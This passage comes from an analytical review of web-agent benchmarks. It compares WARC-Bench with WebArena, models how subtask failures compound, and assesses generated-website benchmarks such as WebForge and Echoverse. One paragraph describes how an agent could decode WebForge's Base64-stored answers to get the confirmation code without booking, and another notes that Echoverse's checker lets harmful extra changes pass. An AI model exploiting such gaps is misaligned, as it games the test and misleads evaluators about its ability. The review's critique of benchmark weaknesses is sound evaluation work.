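The other models were also easy to rank. Four of the six are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the 72B versions would outscore the 7B ones on most benchmarks. WebArena scores in the table range from 3% to 38%, but people usually need a benchmark to choose between models with much closer scores.

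The shared agent software may have raised the correlation too. It shows the model only its last five steps, which Srivastava and colleagues found did little harm on subtasks. On WebArena, this limit gave a model good at using a long history little chance to benefit from it. The comparison is also dated. By May 2026, the agent in *cotomi Act* (2026) completed 75.7% of WebArena, about twice the best score in the table, and it isn't known whether WARC-Bench would rank agents at that level correctly.

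### What training on subtasks improved

The training result is stronger evidence that subtasks matter. After training, the 72B model's WebArena score rose from 15.7% to 26.8%, and the 7B model's from 3.1% to 7.3%. None of the training sites came from WebArena, so the models can't have gained by memorising its shop or forum.

What the models learned is less clear. Most of the improvement on WARC-Bench came from imitating about 12,000 runs by stronger models. Srivastava and colleagues chose these runs partly to teach planning and error correction, and the runs would also have taught the models to use this particular agent software. There is no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of other web data, so the WebArena gains can't be credited to better subtask skills alone.

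A useful way to train agents isn't necessarily a good way to measure them. The trained 72B model and GPT-5 score about the same on WARC-Bench (52.3% and 51.3%), but GPT-5 is 7.3 points ahead on WebArena. One pair of models proves little, but the result fits a common problem with benchmarks, where practising for a test can raise the score more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Planning matters more than subtask skill

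In a further experiment, Srivastava and colleagues tested the link more directly by splitting the agent into a planner and an executor for the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. The planner looks at the page and issues one instruction at a time, such as changing the departure date, and the executor carries it out and reports back. This let the researchers change one model while keeping the other the same.

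| | Executor: Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Executor: trained 72B model | Executor: Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor's WARC-Bench score | 37.3% | 52.3% | 64.8% |
| WebArena-Lite score with Qwen2.5-VL 72B as planner | 22.4% | 24.6% | not tested |
| WebArena-Lite score with Claude Sonnet 4 as planner | 31.8% | 35.8% | 35.3% |

Replacing Qwen with Claude as the planner added 9.5 points with one executor and 11.2 with the other. Replacing Qwen with the trained model as the executor added only 2.2 or 4.0 points, even though the trained model scores 15 points higher than Qwen on WARC-Bench. Claude was no better as an executor than the trained model, although it scores 12.5 points higher on WARC-Bench.

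One reason may be that the planner assigned easier subtasks. Its instructions call for subtasks of one to five actions, while those in WARC-Bench can take up to 20. A good planner may also compensate for a weak executor by trying another route when an instruction fails. In either case, WARC-Bench gives the agent its subtask, so it doesn't test planning, which made the larger difference here.

### How small failure rates add up

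Even an agent that rarely fails a subtask can fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has *k* subtasks, all of them necessary, and the agent completes each with probability *p*. If the failures are independent and the agent never recovers from one, then:

P(task succeeds) = pᵏ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model for individual steps and turn it round to find the longest task an agent would complete half the time:

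k = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per subtask | 5 subtasks | 20 subtasks | Number of subtasks at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 69 |

Under the model, two agents that score 95% and 99% on subtasks would differ by 46 percentage points on tasks with 20 subtasks. Short tasks could therefore rank agents correctly but make large differences in long-task ability look small.

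WARC-Bench scores don't work as the *p* in this formula, though. Claude Sonnet 4's 64.8% would give it an 11% chance of completing a task with five such subtasks, but it completed 38% of WebArena. The formula would match the models' WebArena scores only if the average WebArena task contained 1.1 to 2.2 subtasks, depending on the model, and many contain more. The mismatch is most likely because WARC-Bench's subtasks are harder than those agents usually meet in WebArena, since Srivastava and colleagues deliberately included awkward calendars, pop-ups and pages drawn as images.

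### Why real agents don't follow the formula

The formula can overestimate success on long tasks because it leaves out the work of coordinating their parts. Wang and colleagues selected WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed every time in a baseline run, then joined several into one. If *p* were really 1, the combined tasks should have been just as easy. Instead, success on the web tasks fell sharply after only a few were combined. The selection probably exaggerates the drop a little, since GPT-5-mini may have completed some of the baseline tasks by luck.

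In one recorded failure, the agent had to report the total of its latest cancelled order as part of a longer request. It completed the easy subtask of finding the total, $365.42, but decided to open the video games category before reporting it. It then kept returning to that category until it reached the 60-step limit.

Memory problems cause similar failures. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent filters a shop's products to show only new ones, then much later adds a "Renewed" item to the cart. The condition is still in the text the model receives, but the model no longer acts on it. A benchmark of subtasks would probably miss this, because the agent doesn't have to keep track of the condition for many steps.

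Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, the models made more mistakes on later turns. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, so the problem may be smaller for current agents.

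If a web agent makes an error and doesn't notice it, every later step can go wrong. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent shopping for wireless headphones under $200. The agent dismisses a cookie notice covering the "Add to Cart" button, then proceeds as if it had added the headphones. When it later finds the cart empty, it starts a new search and begins the checkout for a wired pair at $350.

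An agent that checks its cart and goes back to fix mistakes can do much better than the formula predicts. Suppose it notices every failed subtask and can retry once, with the same chance of success. A 95% success rate per subtask then becomes 99.75%, and the chance of completing 20 subtasks rises from 36% to 95%. Retrying only works when the agent can undo the mistake, which is often possible for a wrong date in a form but less often for a placed order.

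Agents can also skip subtasks. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to divide web tasks into intermediate goals. Agents that reach more of these goals are more likely to succeed, but agents sometimes succeed by another route without reaching them all.

An agent completes more long tasks when its failures cluster in certain tasks than when they are spread evenly. Suppose an agent completes every subtask in half of its tasks and 90% of subtasks in the other half. Its average is 95%, but it would complete 56% of tasks with 20 subtasks, compared with 36% if it had a 95% chance of completing each subtask in every task. The average subtask success rate is therefore not enough to predict success on long tasks.

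This clustering also makes it hard to test the formula against real results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure might stay constant for each minute a task would take a human. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve of success against task length can't establish this, since the risk could appear to fall only because some tasks are safer than others. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate the two explanations.

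### Can a model build a cheaper benchmark?

Using WARC-Bench to predict WebArena scores is one case of replacing an expensive benchmark with a small one that ranks models the same way. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build such replacements. It used coding benchmarks instead of web ones: SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software repair tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 command-line tasks.

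Each building agent had 16 hours and a target of 50 new tasks. It received the scores of seven models on the original benchmark and records of their attempts. It wrote tasks and a program to score the answers, tried them on the seven models, and revised them when the models' ranking was wrong. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three the agents had never seen: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

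The table shows how often each new benchmark ranked a pair of models in the same order as the original. Guessing would match the original order about 50% of the time. The table also shows the average difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks.

| Builder | Terminal-Bench: pairs in the right order | Terminal-Bench: average score error | SWE-bench: pairs in the right order | SWE-bench: average score error |
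|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 20.7 points | 59.5% | 22.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 15.3 points | 40.5% | 18.7 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 27.7 points | 57.1% | 8.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 15.8 points | 61.9% | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 33.6 points | 42.9% | 3.0 points |

On average, the ten benchmarks ordered 53% of model pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The average was 56% for pairs of models that the builder could test and 51% for pairs that included an unseen model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench badly overfit to the models used to build it. It correctly ordered 70% of the pairs that the builder could test but only 14% of those with an unseen model.

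These builders may have had models that were harder to rank than WARC-Bench's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version of SWE-bench came within 3 points of the original scores on average but still ranked most pairs of models in the wrong order, which is only likely if many of the models had similar scores. WARC-Bench ranked 14 of its 15 pairs correctly, but its models' scores were mostly far apart. Its correlation of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank the leading agents. The same test with ten closely matched agents from different developers would be more informative.

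### What a matching order can't establish

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how often an agent completes long tasks. Halving every WARC-Bench score would leave its rank correlation with WebArena unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7's version of SWE-bench had the highest rank correlation of the five, 0.59, but it overestimated the models' scores by 22 points on average. A developer choosing between two models might only need the ranking, but a company deciding whether to let an agent place orders unsupervised needs to know how often it gets them wrong.

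Comparisons with people show that subtask scores can be misleading predictors of success on long tasks. Three people who had not helped create WARC-Bench completed 87% of its 60 real development tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 82%. On WebArena, the students tested by Zhou and colleagues completed 78% of their sample, while Claude completed 38% of the tasks, excluding those that use the map site. The samples differ, and WARC-Bench's test tasks are harder than its development tasks, but Claude looks nearly as capable as a person on the short tasks and about half as capable on the long ones.

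## Websites generated by language models

An archived page has no server to save an order or a booking, so an agent can't complete most errands on it. A language model can write a new site that does save them. It writes the pages and the code behind them, fills the site with products or accounts, and often writes the tasks and the programs that check the results. Because the builders have all the code and data, they can reset the site and look up exactly what an agent changed. However, anything the model wrote may contain mistakes.

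### A wedding booking in four stages

*WebForge* uses four AI agents in turn to plan a task, generate a website for it, refine the site and validate the result. Every task has its own site. The appendix shows each stage for one example, a wedding booking at the fictional Grand Estate Gardens in May 2026.

Two models plan the task. Gemini 3 Pro writes a draft at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied, and Claude 4.5 Opus then checks the logic and adds complications. The finished request asks for a date when the venue is in one of its two cheaper price bands and its white roses are in full bloom, on a Saturday if possible, with premium catering for 80 guests. One chart on the site shows prices by date and another shows when each flower blooms. The two conditions overlap from May 15 to May 19, and the only Saturday in that range is May 16. The planner also works out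 the bill:

$3,200 (venue) + 80 × $90 (catering) + 10% service fee = $11,440

The generating agent then builds the site. It studies the layout of real wedding websites, collects or creates photographs, and runs a program to draw the two charts so that they show the planned dates. For this task it made eight pages, and the site saves the booking in the browser's storage.

An agent that completes the booking sees a confirmation code, which it has to report along with the total. If the agent chooses the wrong catering or books the Friday, it gets a different code in the same format, so the page doesn't show that it made a mistake. A language model compares the agent's report with the expected answer.

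The refining agent looks for faults in the site's code. Links to the blog and contact page led nowhere, so the agent wrote ten more pages. It replaced the browser's built-in warning boxes, which can freeze an automated browser, with messages on the page. It added a cookie notice that appears after one second and an advertisement for a private tour that appears after 5 to 15 seconds. Other sites in the benchmark simulate slow network responses.

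The validating agent reads the planned solution and carries it out in a real browser, with a limit of 50 steps. It completed the wedding booking in 24 steps and about six minutes. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed this stage. The pass rate was 88.9% for tasks about finding information and 63.9% for shopping and other consumer transactions. The method therefore fails most often on tasks that change something on the site, which are also the tasks that archives can't support.

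The earlier stages make a large difference. Without the second planning model, 59.5% of tasks passed, and removing the refining agent as well lowered the figure to 51.4%.

### Seven difficulty settings

The planner sets seven kinds of difficulty, each at one of three levels.

| Setting | What it describes | Example of the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Jump depth | Page changes from start to finish | Six or more |
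| Jump breadth | Links or options to consider on one page | Six or more |
| Page interaction | Actions on one page | A complex form with several stages |
| Visual complexity | Reliance on images and charts | Comparing two charts |
| Information complexity | How easy the key facts are to find | Facts buried in a long document |
| Reasoning and calculation | Work needed to reach the answer | Several linked deductions |
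| Risk | Actions the agent can't undo | An irreversible action without an obvious warning |

A Level 1 task has no settings at the hardest value and at most two at the middle value. A Level 3 task has at least two at the hardest value and two at the middle value. The wedding task is at Level 3 because of its jump depth, charts and reasoning.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
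| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 74.7% | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4% | 73.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.9% | 31.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 26.9% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 12.7% |

The difficulty levels separate the models well, with the top four within about six points of each other at Level 1 and 27 points apart at Level 3. Level 3 tasks are also long. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 44.6 browser actions per task at Level 3, compared with 12.2 at Level 1. All of these models are now several generations old, so current agents would probably score higher.

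The individual settings are harder to interpret because they tend to rise together. The rank correlation between jump depth and reasoning is 0.754, so an agent that fails tasks with many page changes may be failing because of the reasoning they require. Some levels also have very few tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 23.1% at the highest level of risk comes from completing three of 13 tasks.

A builder could avoid the first problem by generating pairs of tasks that differ in one setting. The pipeline lets users fix individual settings, but the published benchmark doesn't use that option. Fixing individual settings would be much harder on a site like WebArena's shop.

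### What the validator can miss

The validator shows that someone with the solution can follow it to the expected answer, but a tested agent has only the request. In the wedding task, the booking form has fields for a contact name and an email address, but the request includes neither. The validator typed "Sarah Jenkins" as the name. A careful agent might stop to ask the user for a name, and would then fail the task.

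When the validator typed May 16, 2026 into the date field, the site recorded a date in the year 516 and a venue price of $0. The validator tried several formats before it found that it had to click on another field to update the price. *WebForge* presents this as a realistic test of recovering from errors. It could also be a quirk of how the test software types into date fields, which a person choosing the date by hand might never notice. The task passed validation, so part of an agent's score on it depends on getting past this problem.

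A correct run doesn't test what the site does after an incorrect one, so the validator would miss a bug that gave the correct code to an agent that ordered the wrong catering. It would also miss inconsistencies between the plan and the finished site over what counts as correct. The user wants a Saturday "if possible", and the plan gives 75% credit for another date that meets the conditions, but the site gives that booking a code that the benchmark lists as wrong.

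The validator also doesn't test whether an agent can cheat. The site stores its answers in a data file in Base64, which *WebForge* calls encryption. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as text, and anyone can reverse it without a key. An agent that managed to open the file could decode the confirmation code without making a booking.

Of the 934 tasks in *WebForge*, 107 were not solved by any of the 14 model set-ups tested. *WebForge* treats these as the hardest part of the benchmark, but some may be faulty. Fifteen of them are at Level 1, where about ten of the 14 set-ups solved the average task. Miyai and colleagues found that 58.5% of unsolved WebArena tasks were faulty. At that rate, about 63 of the 107 would be faulty, or nearly 7% of the benchmark. The true share could be much higher or lower, because *WebForge* doesn't report any human review of the finished tasks.

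### Realism, reproducibility and scale

*WebForge* claims to be the first benchmark to combine realism, reproducibility and scale. Tests on real sites are hard to reproduce because the sites change, hand-built copies are less realistic because they lack pop-ups and other distractions, and both are hard to scale because people have to write the tasks.

The generated sites look realistic, with real photographs and product information, but their functions are much more limited. The wedding site's search page returns the same five venues whatever the agent searches for, and four of them lead to a page that says "Content Unavailable". These dead ends, like those on recorded pages, alert an agent to a mistake that it would have to notice by itself on a real site. According to the paper, generated sites also can't reproduce several people editing the same document, or prices that change by the second.

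Results are easier to reproduce because the files don't change and anyone can open them. Runs can still differ because the tour advertisement appears after a random delay. It may cover the search box for one agent and appear after another has moved on. Using the same sequence of delays for every agent would make comparisons fairer.

The pipeline can produce many tasks, but *WebForge* doesn't report what they cost to generate. Each site serves only one task, so its cost isn't spread over several tasks as it is in WebArena. Rejected candidates also add to the cost. If every candidate costs the same, an acceptance rate of 74.1% means each accepted task costs about 1.35 times as much as a candidate (1 / 0.741).

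### Writing the tests before the site

A single-task site is simple to validate but wasteful. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates sites that each support eight to ten tasks, mainly for training agents. Getting all the pages of such a site to work together is difficult. If a model writes a shop's product page and cart page separately, they may store prices in different formats, and the cart won't work.

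The system starts with a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot of a real website for the visual style. A model writes the tasks first, then uses them to decide what data the site needs and which functions all the pages will share. Next, the system generates the site's data, and models write the code and its tests in parallel. If a task is to find products under $50 and the data contains two, a test checks that the search returns exactly those two. When a test fails, a model gets the expected and actual results and rewrites the code, for up to eight rounds. On one industrial equipment site, nine of ten tests passed at first. The function for requesting a product demonstration returned nothing, and the model fixed it in one round.

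The checkers use the site's internal state, which isn't available on a live site. For a newsletter subscription, for example, the checker looks for evidence that the agent submitted the form with the right options, that the site saved a matching record and that the confirmation appeared. Each of these earns a share of the score.

Generating a site with GPT-5 takes about 20 minutes and costs about $1.93, or roughly 19 to 24 cents per task with eight to ten tasks per site. After eight rounds, 1.5% of sites still had a failing test. People then reviewed 100 tasks to check that each was clear and possible and had a working checker, and 95 passed. Given the sample size, the true share of tasks that would pass is probably between 89% and 98%.

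The generated websites look less reliable in an independent test, WebGen-Bench, in which an agent tries out the functions of 101 generated sites. Zhang and colleagues' system scored 85.6%, compared with 81.2% for OpenAI's Codex, but many functions were still incomplete or broken. Some of the recorded failures may be the testing agent's errors. Another reason for the gap is that the system's own tests cover only the functions its tasks need. Zhang and colleagues argue that nothing else has to work for training, but this is a serious limitation for evaluation. An agent that takes an unexpected but sensible route may reach an untested, broken function, and the benchmark would record the agent as failing.

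The system also leaves out logins and multiple users by design, so it cannot support a task such as sharing a file with a colleague who then opens it from another account.

### Building a site from a state diagram

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWebWorld*, begin with a description of everything a user can do on the site. This description is a finite state machine. Each state *s* consists of the current page and the values that matter on it, such as the search text or the contents of the cart. Each action *a* has conditions and effects:

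next state = *s* with the effects of *a* applied, if the conditions hold; otherwise *s*

For example, "Add to cart" might require the user to have chosen a size and colour, and would then put that item in the cart. GPT-5.1 writes and checks the diagram, and Gemini 3 Pro turns it into a working site.

A program can then find tasks by searching the diagram. It explores every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on until it reaches a goal. The first route it finds is the shortest, so the builder knows the minimum number of actions for the task, the measure of length that Wang and colleagues proposed. That minimum would be wrong if the finished site had a shortcut missing from the diagram.

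Each action in the diagram corresponds to particular clicks and typing, so the program can replay the whole route on the finished site. It discards the route if a button is missing or doesn't work. This produced 11,663 verified runs on 29 sites, averaging 21.9 steps per run.

A model writes the task's instruction only after the search has found a route. In one example, the steps are accepting cookies, allowing access to the user's location, sorting a list, and then creating a rule that sends an email whenever someone adds a record. The model must turn those clicks into a goal that a person might have. Replaying the route can show that the buttons work, but not that the instruction is clear or correct.

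The reported price of $0.04 per run is correct and includes the sites, instructions and written reasoning for training, which cost $447 in total.

| Stage | Total cost | Needed for a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| State diagrams | $57.10 | Yes |
| Websites | $52.26 | Yes |
| Instructions | $65.84 | Yes |
| Written reasoning for each step | $272.17 | No |

The diagrams and websites cost about $3.77 per site. Many of the runs are different routes through the same task, and when Wu and colleagues kept only one run per task, 1,215 remained. A benchmark builder would therefore pay about 14 cents per distinct task, excluding the cost of the written reasoning and any human review.

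### Copies of real websites and sites from manuals

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, start with screenshots of a real site. In their system, VeriEnv, a coding agent builds a copy with a real database, then tests it in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. The agent also writes commands for querying the database directly. The checkers use these commands, which are hidden from the agents being tested.

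One task on a copy of an apartment-listing site is to sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price, lowest first, and report the first one. A program runs the same query on the database and finds Reed-Hill Apartments. This shows that the task has an answer and gives the checker that answer.

The benchmark has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, about 50 per site. Each site cost an average of $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes, including debugging and writing the tasks, so each task cost about 7 cents. In a separate analysis of 136 sites, 39 (29%) failed. Common causes included missing start-up scripts and failed task generation. If failed sites cost as much as successful ones, each working site would cost about $5.

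Four graduate students tested a sample of about 30 items, with two people reviewing each one. They rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5. Navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked 88% of the time and search 81%. The students could carry out 90% of the tasks, and the checkers gave the right verdict for 76%. Because the sample was so small, the checkers' true accuracy could be from about 60% to nearly 90%.

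The most common checker error came from resetting some sites that fill their databases with random data, because each reset produced different data. The cheapest apartment in Columbus would then have a new name, while the checker still expected Reed-Hill. Chae and colleagues found that running the query again fixes such errors. Saving a copy of the original database would prevent them, but a generated site doesn't automatically have a reliable reset.

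Video sites are difficult to recreate, so a coding agent copying one may use sample clips in place of the original videos. A WebArena-Pro task such as finding out whether an electronics video shows any soldering would need a suitable video as well as a working page.

In *WebArena-Infinity*, Shuyan Zhou (2026), the lead author of WebArena, uses coding agents and browser agents to turn product manuals and similar documents into 10 environments with 1,260 tasks. A manual describes what a product does as well as how it looks, including features that a screenshot would miss. Each environment has an average of 126 tasks, close to WebArena's 135, so the cost of each site is spread over many tasks. The process still needs some human attention. The instructions for running the software say to keep crashed machines on so that someone can investigate.

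### Deeper sites and repeated repairs

In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft put more work into fewer sites. They built ten applications for training and testing agents, including an email service, a bank and a lodging marketplace. They consider a site "deep" if it supports every step of the tasks people will use it for and saves the results precisely enough to check. By that definition, a booking site that can't record the number of guests is shallow, even if it has many pages.

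The lodging site, EchoStay, has 23 database tables and about 3,700 listings from public Airbnb data. An agent that searches for the wrong city or opens the wrong listing sees a real alternative, which the wedding site can't offer. Other applications connect several users, so a message sent from one account appears in another.

People write a few example scenarios, and AI agents turn them into a specification and a list of claims that software can test. Some agents build the site, others test it, and others group the failures by cause and repair them. The site moves to the next stage when at least 95% of the claims hold. The tasks then go through the same process. A testing agent decides whether a task is possible by using the site, reading its code and querying its database. It can therefore recognise a hard but possible task that a filter based on one agent's success would reject.

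This approach finds faults that people overlook. On one kind of site, a person could easily set the number of guests, but an agent couldn't operate the control, so the number stayed at its default and every booking task that depended on it failed. A single repair fixed all of these tasks. *WebForge*'s validator encountered a similar fault with the wedding date but still passed the task.

Faults in a generated site can greatly lower the score of a model trained on it. Pandya and colleagues trained a model on one site before and after repairing it, and the model's score rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. But real websites have awkward controls, so a builder who fixes every control that agents struggle with makes the benchmark easier than the web. The Microsoft team's rule against weakening a task's goal doesn't prevent this, because replacing a difficult control leaves the goal unchanged.

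Each run gets its own copy of the database. When the run ends, software lists the differences from the original, and a language model checks that they include the required change. It ignores other changes, so an agent doesn't fail for something harmless, such as starring an email it was asked to mark as read. Harmful extra changes also pass, although a stricter checker could find them in the list of differences.

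### One control in many designs

Language models tend to produce similar designs. Zhang and colleagues counter this by giving the model a screenshot of a different real site each time. In comparisons with Codex, GPT-5 judged their pages closer to the screenshot 69% of the time. People agreed with GPT-5 in 91% of a sample of its judgements, which also covered two other coding tools. This shows that the method can copy a style, but not that the sites behave differently, since two shops with different colours and fonts may still have the same date field.

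Pandya and colleagues varied the controls themselves. For training, they generated 100 pages with six kinds of date picker. They tested agents on 80 more pages with ten other kinds, such as scroll wheels and calendars for choosing a financial quarter. Some tasks also require the agent to work out the date, such as the last Thursday of January 2026. They did the same for search filters. In the table, "familiar" controls are the kinds the model was trained on.

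| Model | Date pickers, familiar | Date pickers, new | Filters, familiar | Filters, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 60.0% | 34.0% | 76.0% | 62.8% |
| Small model after training | 87.2% | 52.0% | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.8% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 82.8% |

After training, the small model was less than three points behind GPT-5.4 on familiar date pickers but nearly 43 points behind on new ones. A benchmark with only the familiar designs would have made the two models look almost equal. On filters, the trained model did about as well as GPT-5.4 with both familiar and new designs. The date-picker result is a strong argument for using generated pages to test particular skills, because making 80 versions by hand would take a long time, and a collection of recordings would include only the designs someone had found.

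Even varied pages can share patterns that come from the model that wrote them, such as where buttons appear or how instructions are worded. These patterns might make the pages easier for models from the same family. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus planned the wedding task, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the two highest scores on *WebForge*'s benchmark. The two top scorers may simply have been the best agents. Generating the same tasks with another company's models and comparing the rankings would help show whether the choice of generating model affects the results.

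### The price of finding faults

Generation is cheap in every project that reports its cost, but the evidence about quality is uneven.

| Project | Generation cost | Failures found automatically | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | $1.93 per site, with 8 to 10 tasks | 1.5% of sites, after repairs | 95 of 100 tasks passed |
| Chae and colleagues | $3.60 per site, with about 50 tasks | 39 of 136 sites | 90% of tasks possible; 76% of checkers correct |
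| Wu and colleagues | $3.77 per site | A small fraction of runs | None; the method relies on replay |
| *WebForge* | Not reported | 326 of 1,260 tasks | None reported |

These error rates aren't necessarily higher than those of hand-built benchmarks, such as the roughly 20% that Miyai and colleagues found in WebArena. But a generated benchmark can grow to thousands of tasks before anyone checks them.

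Low scores are not evidence that the tasks are good, because broken tasks would lower scores too. The summary of WebArena-Infinity suggests that its tasks are meaningfully complex because agents do worse on them than on hand-built benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues argue similarly about their own sites. Wu and colleagues compared their sites with live ones, but used only 25 tasks from two sites. One agent completed five tasks and the other completed four, which is too few to say much about difficulty.

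As a rough estimate, generating all 149 of Chae and colleagues' sites, with their tasks, would cost about $540 at the average price. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each task, as reviewers did for the invalid examples in AgentHorizon, checking all 7,400 would take 1,850 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $37,000, nearly 70 times as much as generation. Cheaper models would reduce only the cost of generation.

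Checking a random sample of 100 tasks would take 25 hours and give a fair estimate of the error rate, but it would leave most of the faulty tasks in place. Reviewers can find more of them by starting with the tasks that every agent fails. *WebForge* has 107 such tasks, which would take about 27 hours to check. Reviewers would also need to check some tasks that agents passed, to look for false successes.

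## Making tasks longer and harder automatically

Writing a long task by hand can take many hours, even when the website exists. Researchers have tried to automate this by combining facts from different pages, joining small tasks into workflows, adding choices to a puzzle, or making the agent wait for something to happen. Some of these methods only add work, while others also make later steps depend on earlier ones.

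### Questions that need two pages

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GTA*, turn existing websites into question-answering tasks:

1. A program crawls a site by following its links outward from page to page. It saves each page's accessibility tree and the shortest route it has found to that page.
2. A language model describes each page, so that software can search for pages with related content.
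3. The program picks a starting page, retrieves several related pages and chooses one of them at random.
4. A language model reads both pages and writes a question that needs information from each, along with the answer.
5. Automatic checks reject questions that are really two separate questions, have a wrong answer, are ambiguous, or can't be answered by following the site's links.

The crawl produces a graph in which the pages are points and the links are arrows between them. A task consists of a question, an answer and a shortest route *P\** through the graph. Huang and colleagues call a task "multi-hop of order *n*" if:

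number of pages on *P\** with evidence needed for the answer ≥ n, where n > 1

The model that writes the questions is given only two pages, so most tasks need evidence from just two. The route may pass through other pages, but they only add clicks. Huang and colleagues call these tasks "long-horizon" in their title, although the chain of evidence is short.

The check for separate questions rejects a question that asks for a baseball team's starting pitcher and a link to its list of players, because neither part helps answer the other. The ambiguity check rejects a question about when "the team" last won a championship, but accepts the question if it names the Lakers. That answer will change on the live site if the Lakers win again, but would stay the same on an archived copy.

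Huang and colleagues used more than 50 websites to generate 5,000 single-site tasks and 600 that combine information from different health or finance sites. Human checkers saw the question, the answer and both source pages for 100 tasks, and agreed with 87% of the answers. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 79% and 92%. If 13% of all 5,600 answers are wrong, about 730 tasks are faulty.

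The questions are hard to answer from search results alone. A model that saw only the short extracts in Google's results answered 14% of them correctly, compared with 95% of the information-seeking tasks from AgentTrek, a system that generates tasks from online tutorials. However, annotators rated the questions less realistic than AgentTrek's tasks, at 1.53 compared with 1.98 on a three-point scale. The annotators rated only 20 tasks from each set and didn't agree closely with each other, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

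One of the published examples looks strange, though. It asks whether Derek Hill or Caleb Ferguson has more career strikeouts. Hill is an outfielder and Ferguson is a pitcher, so the question compares how many times Hill struck out with how many batters Ferguson struck out. A program that pairs similar pages can easily produce a question like this, but a baseball fan probably wouldn't ask it.

Huang and colleagues deliberately left out forms, checkouts and logins, so most of these tasks would also work on archived pages. The main risk would be agents running searches that nobody had recorded, since they relied too much on search boxes in 40 of 100 sampled failed runs.

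Crawling links also misses functions that depend on buttons and forms. *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) maps WebArena's sites by trying the controls and recording how each page changes. It uses the maps to generate 822 training tasks, but these average only about 5.5 steps.

### The cost of checking a ten-cent task

Huang and colleagues paid about $10 to describe roughly 2,000 pages and generate 100 tasks, or $0.10 per task. Most of the money was spent describing the pages, so further tasks from the same pages would cost less.

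Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check each task and earns $30 an hour. Each check would cost $5, or 50 times as much as generating the task. The full set of 5,600 tasks would cost $560 to generate and $28,000 to check. Even at $10 an hour, checking would cost about 17 times as much as generation.

Rejected tasks also add to the cost of the ones that remain:

cost per usable task = (generation + checking) / share that pass

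If 87% pass, each usable task costs ($0.10 + $5) / 0.87, or about $5.86. Writing tasks by hand costs much more. At the same wage, the 0.6 hours per task that Miyai and colleagues spent on WebChoreArena would cost $18, and most of the other hand-written projects took far longer.

The saving would probably be smaller for very long tasks. A question based on ten pages might still cost only cents to generate, but the person checking it would have to read all ten.

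### Joining small tasks into workflows

Another way to make long tasks is to join short ones that already work. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) does this with tasks on ServiceNow's business software. Each small task in the original WorkArena has a program that completes it in a browser and another that checks the result. *WorkArena++* combines these programs to make longer tasks.

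In one workflow, the agent sets up a new employee. It opens the list of users, creates an account, finds the equipment catalogue, orders a laptop and assigns it to that person. Software can run the solution programs one after another to complete the whole workflow and show that it is possible.

People wrote the building blocks and chose combinations that make sense, so the process isn't fully automatic. But once a workflow exists, software can fill it with thousands of different sets of names, products or other details. The tasks differ in their workflows and details, but all use the same business platform.

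Boisvert and colleagues made two versions of each of their 341 workflows, for a total of 682 tasks. One version gives the agent the steps directly, such as opening a list of expenses, filtering it by a given code and deleting the duplicates. The other makes the same work harder by telling the agent only to complete a task shown in a ticket, so in this case it has to look up the company's rules for handling expenses.

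GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the tasks with explicit steps and none of those with tickets, though current agents would probably do much better. People completed 93.9% of a smaller sample of each version, so having to look up the instructions didn't seem to affect their success.

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process, mainly for desktop tasks. A language model generates a small task, and an agent carries it out. A model then generates a follow-up task based on the resulting screen. After several rounds, another model summarises everything the agent did as one larger request. The agent being tested is given only this summary, so it has to work out the steps itself.

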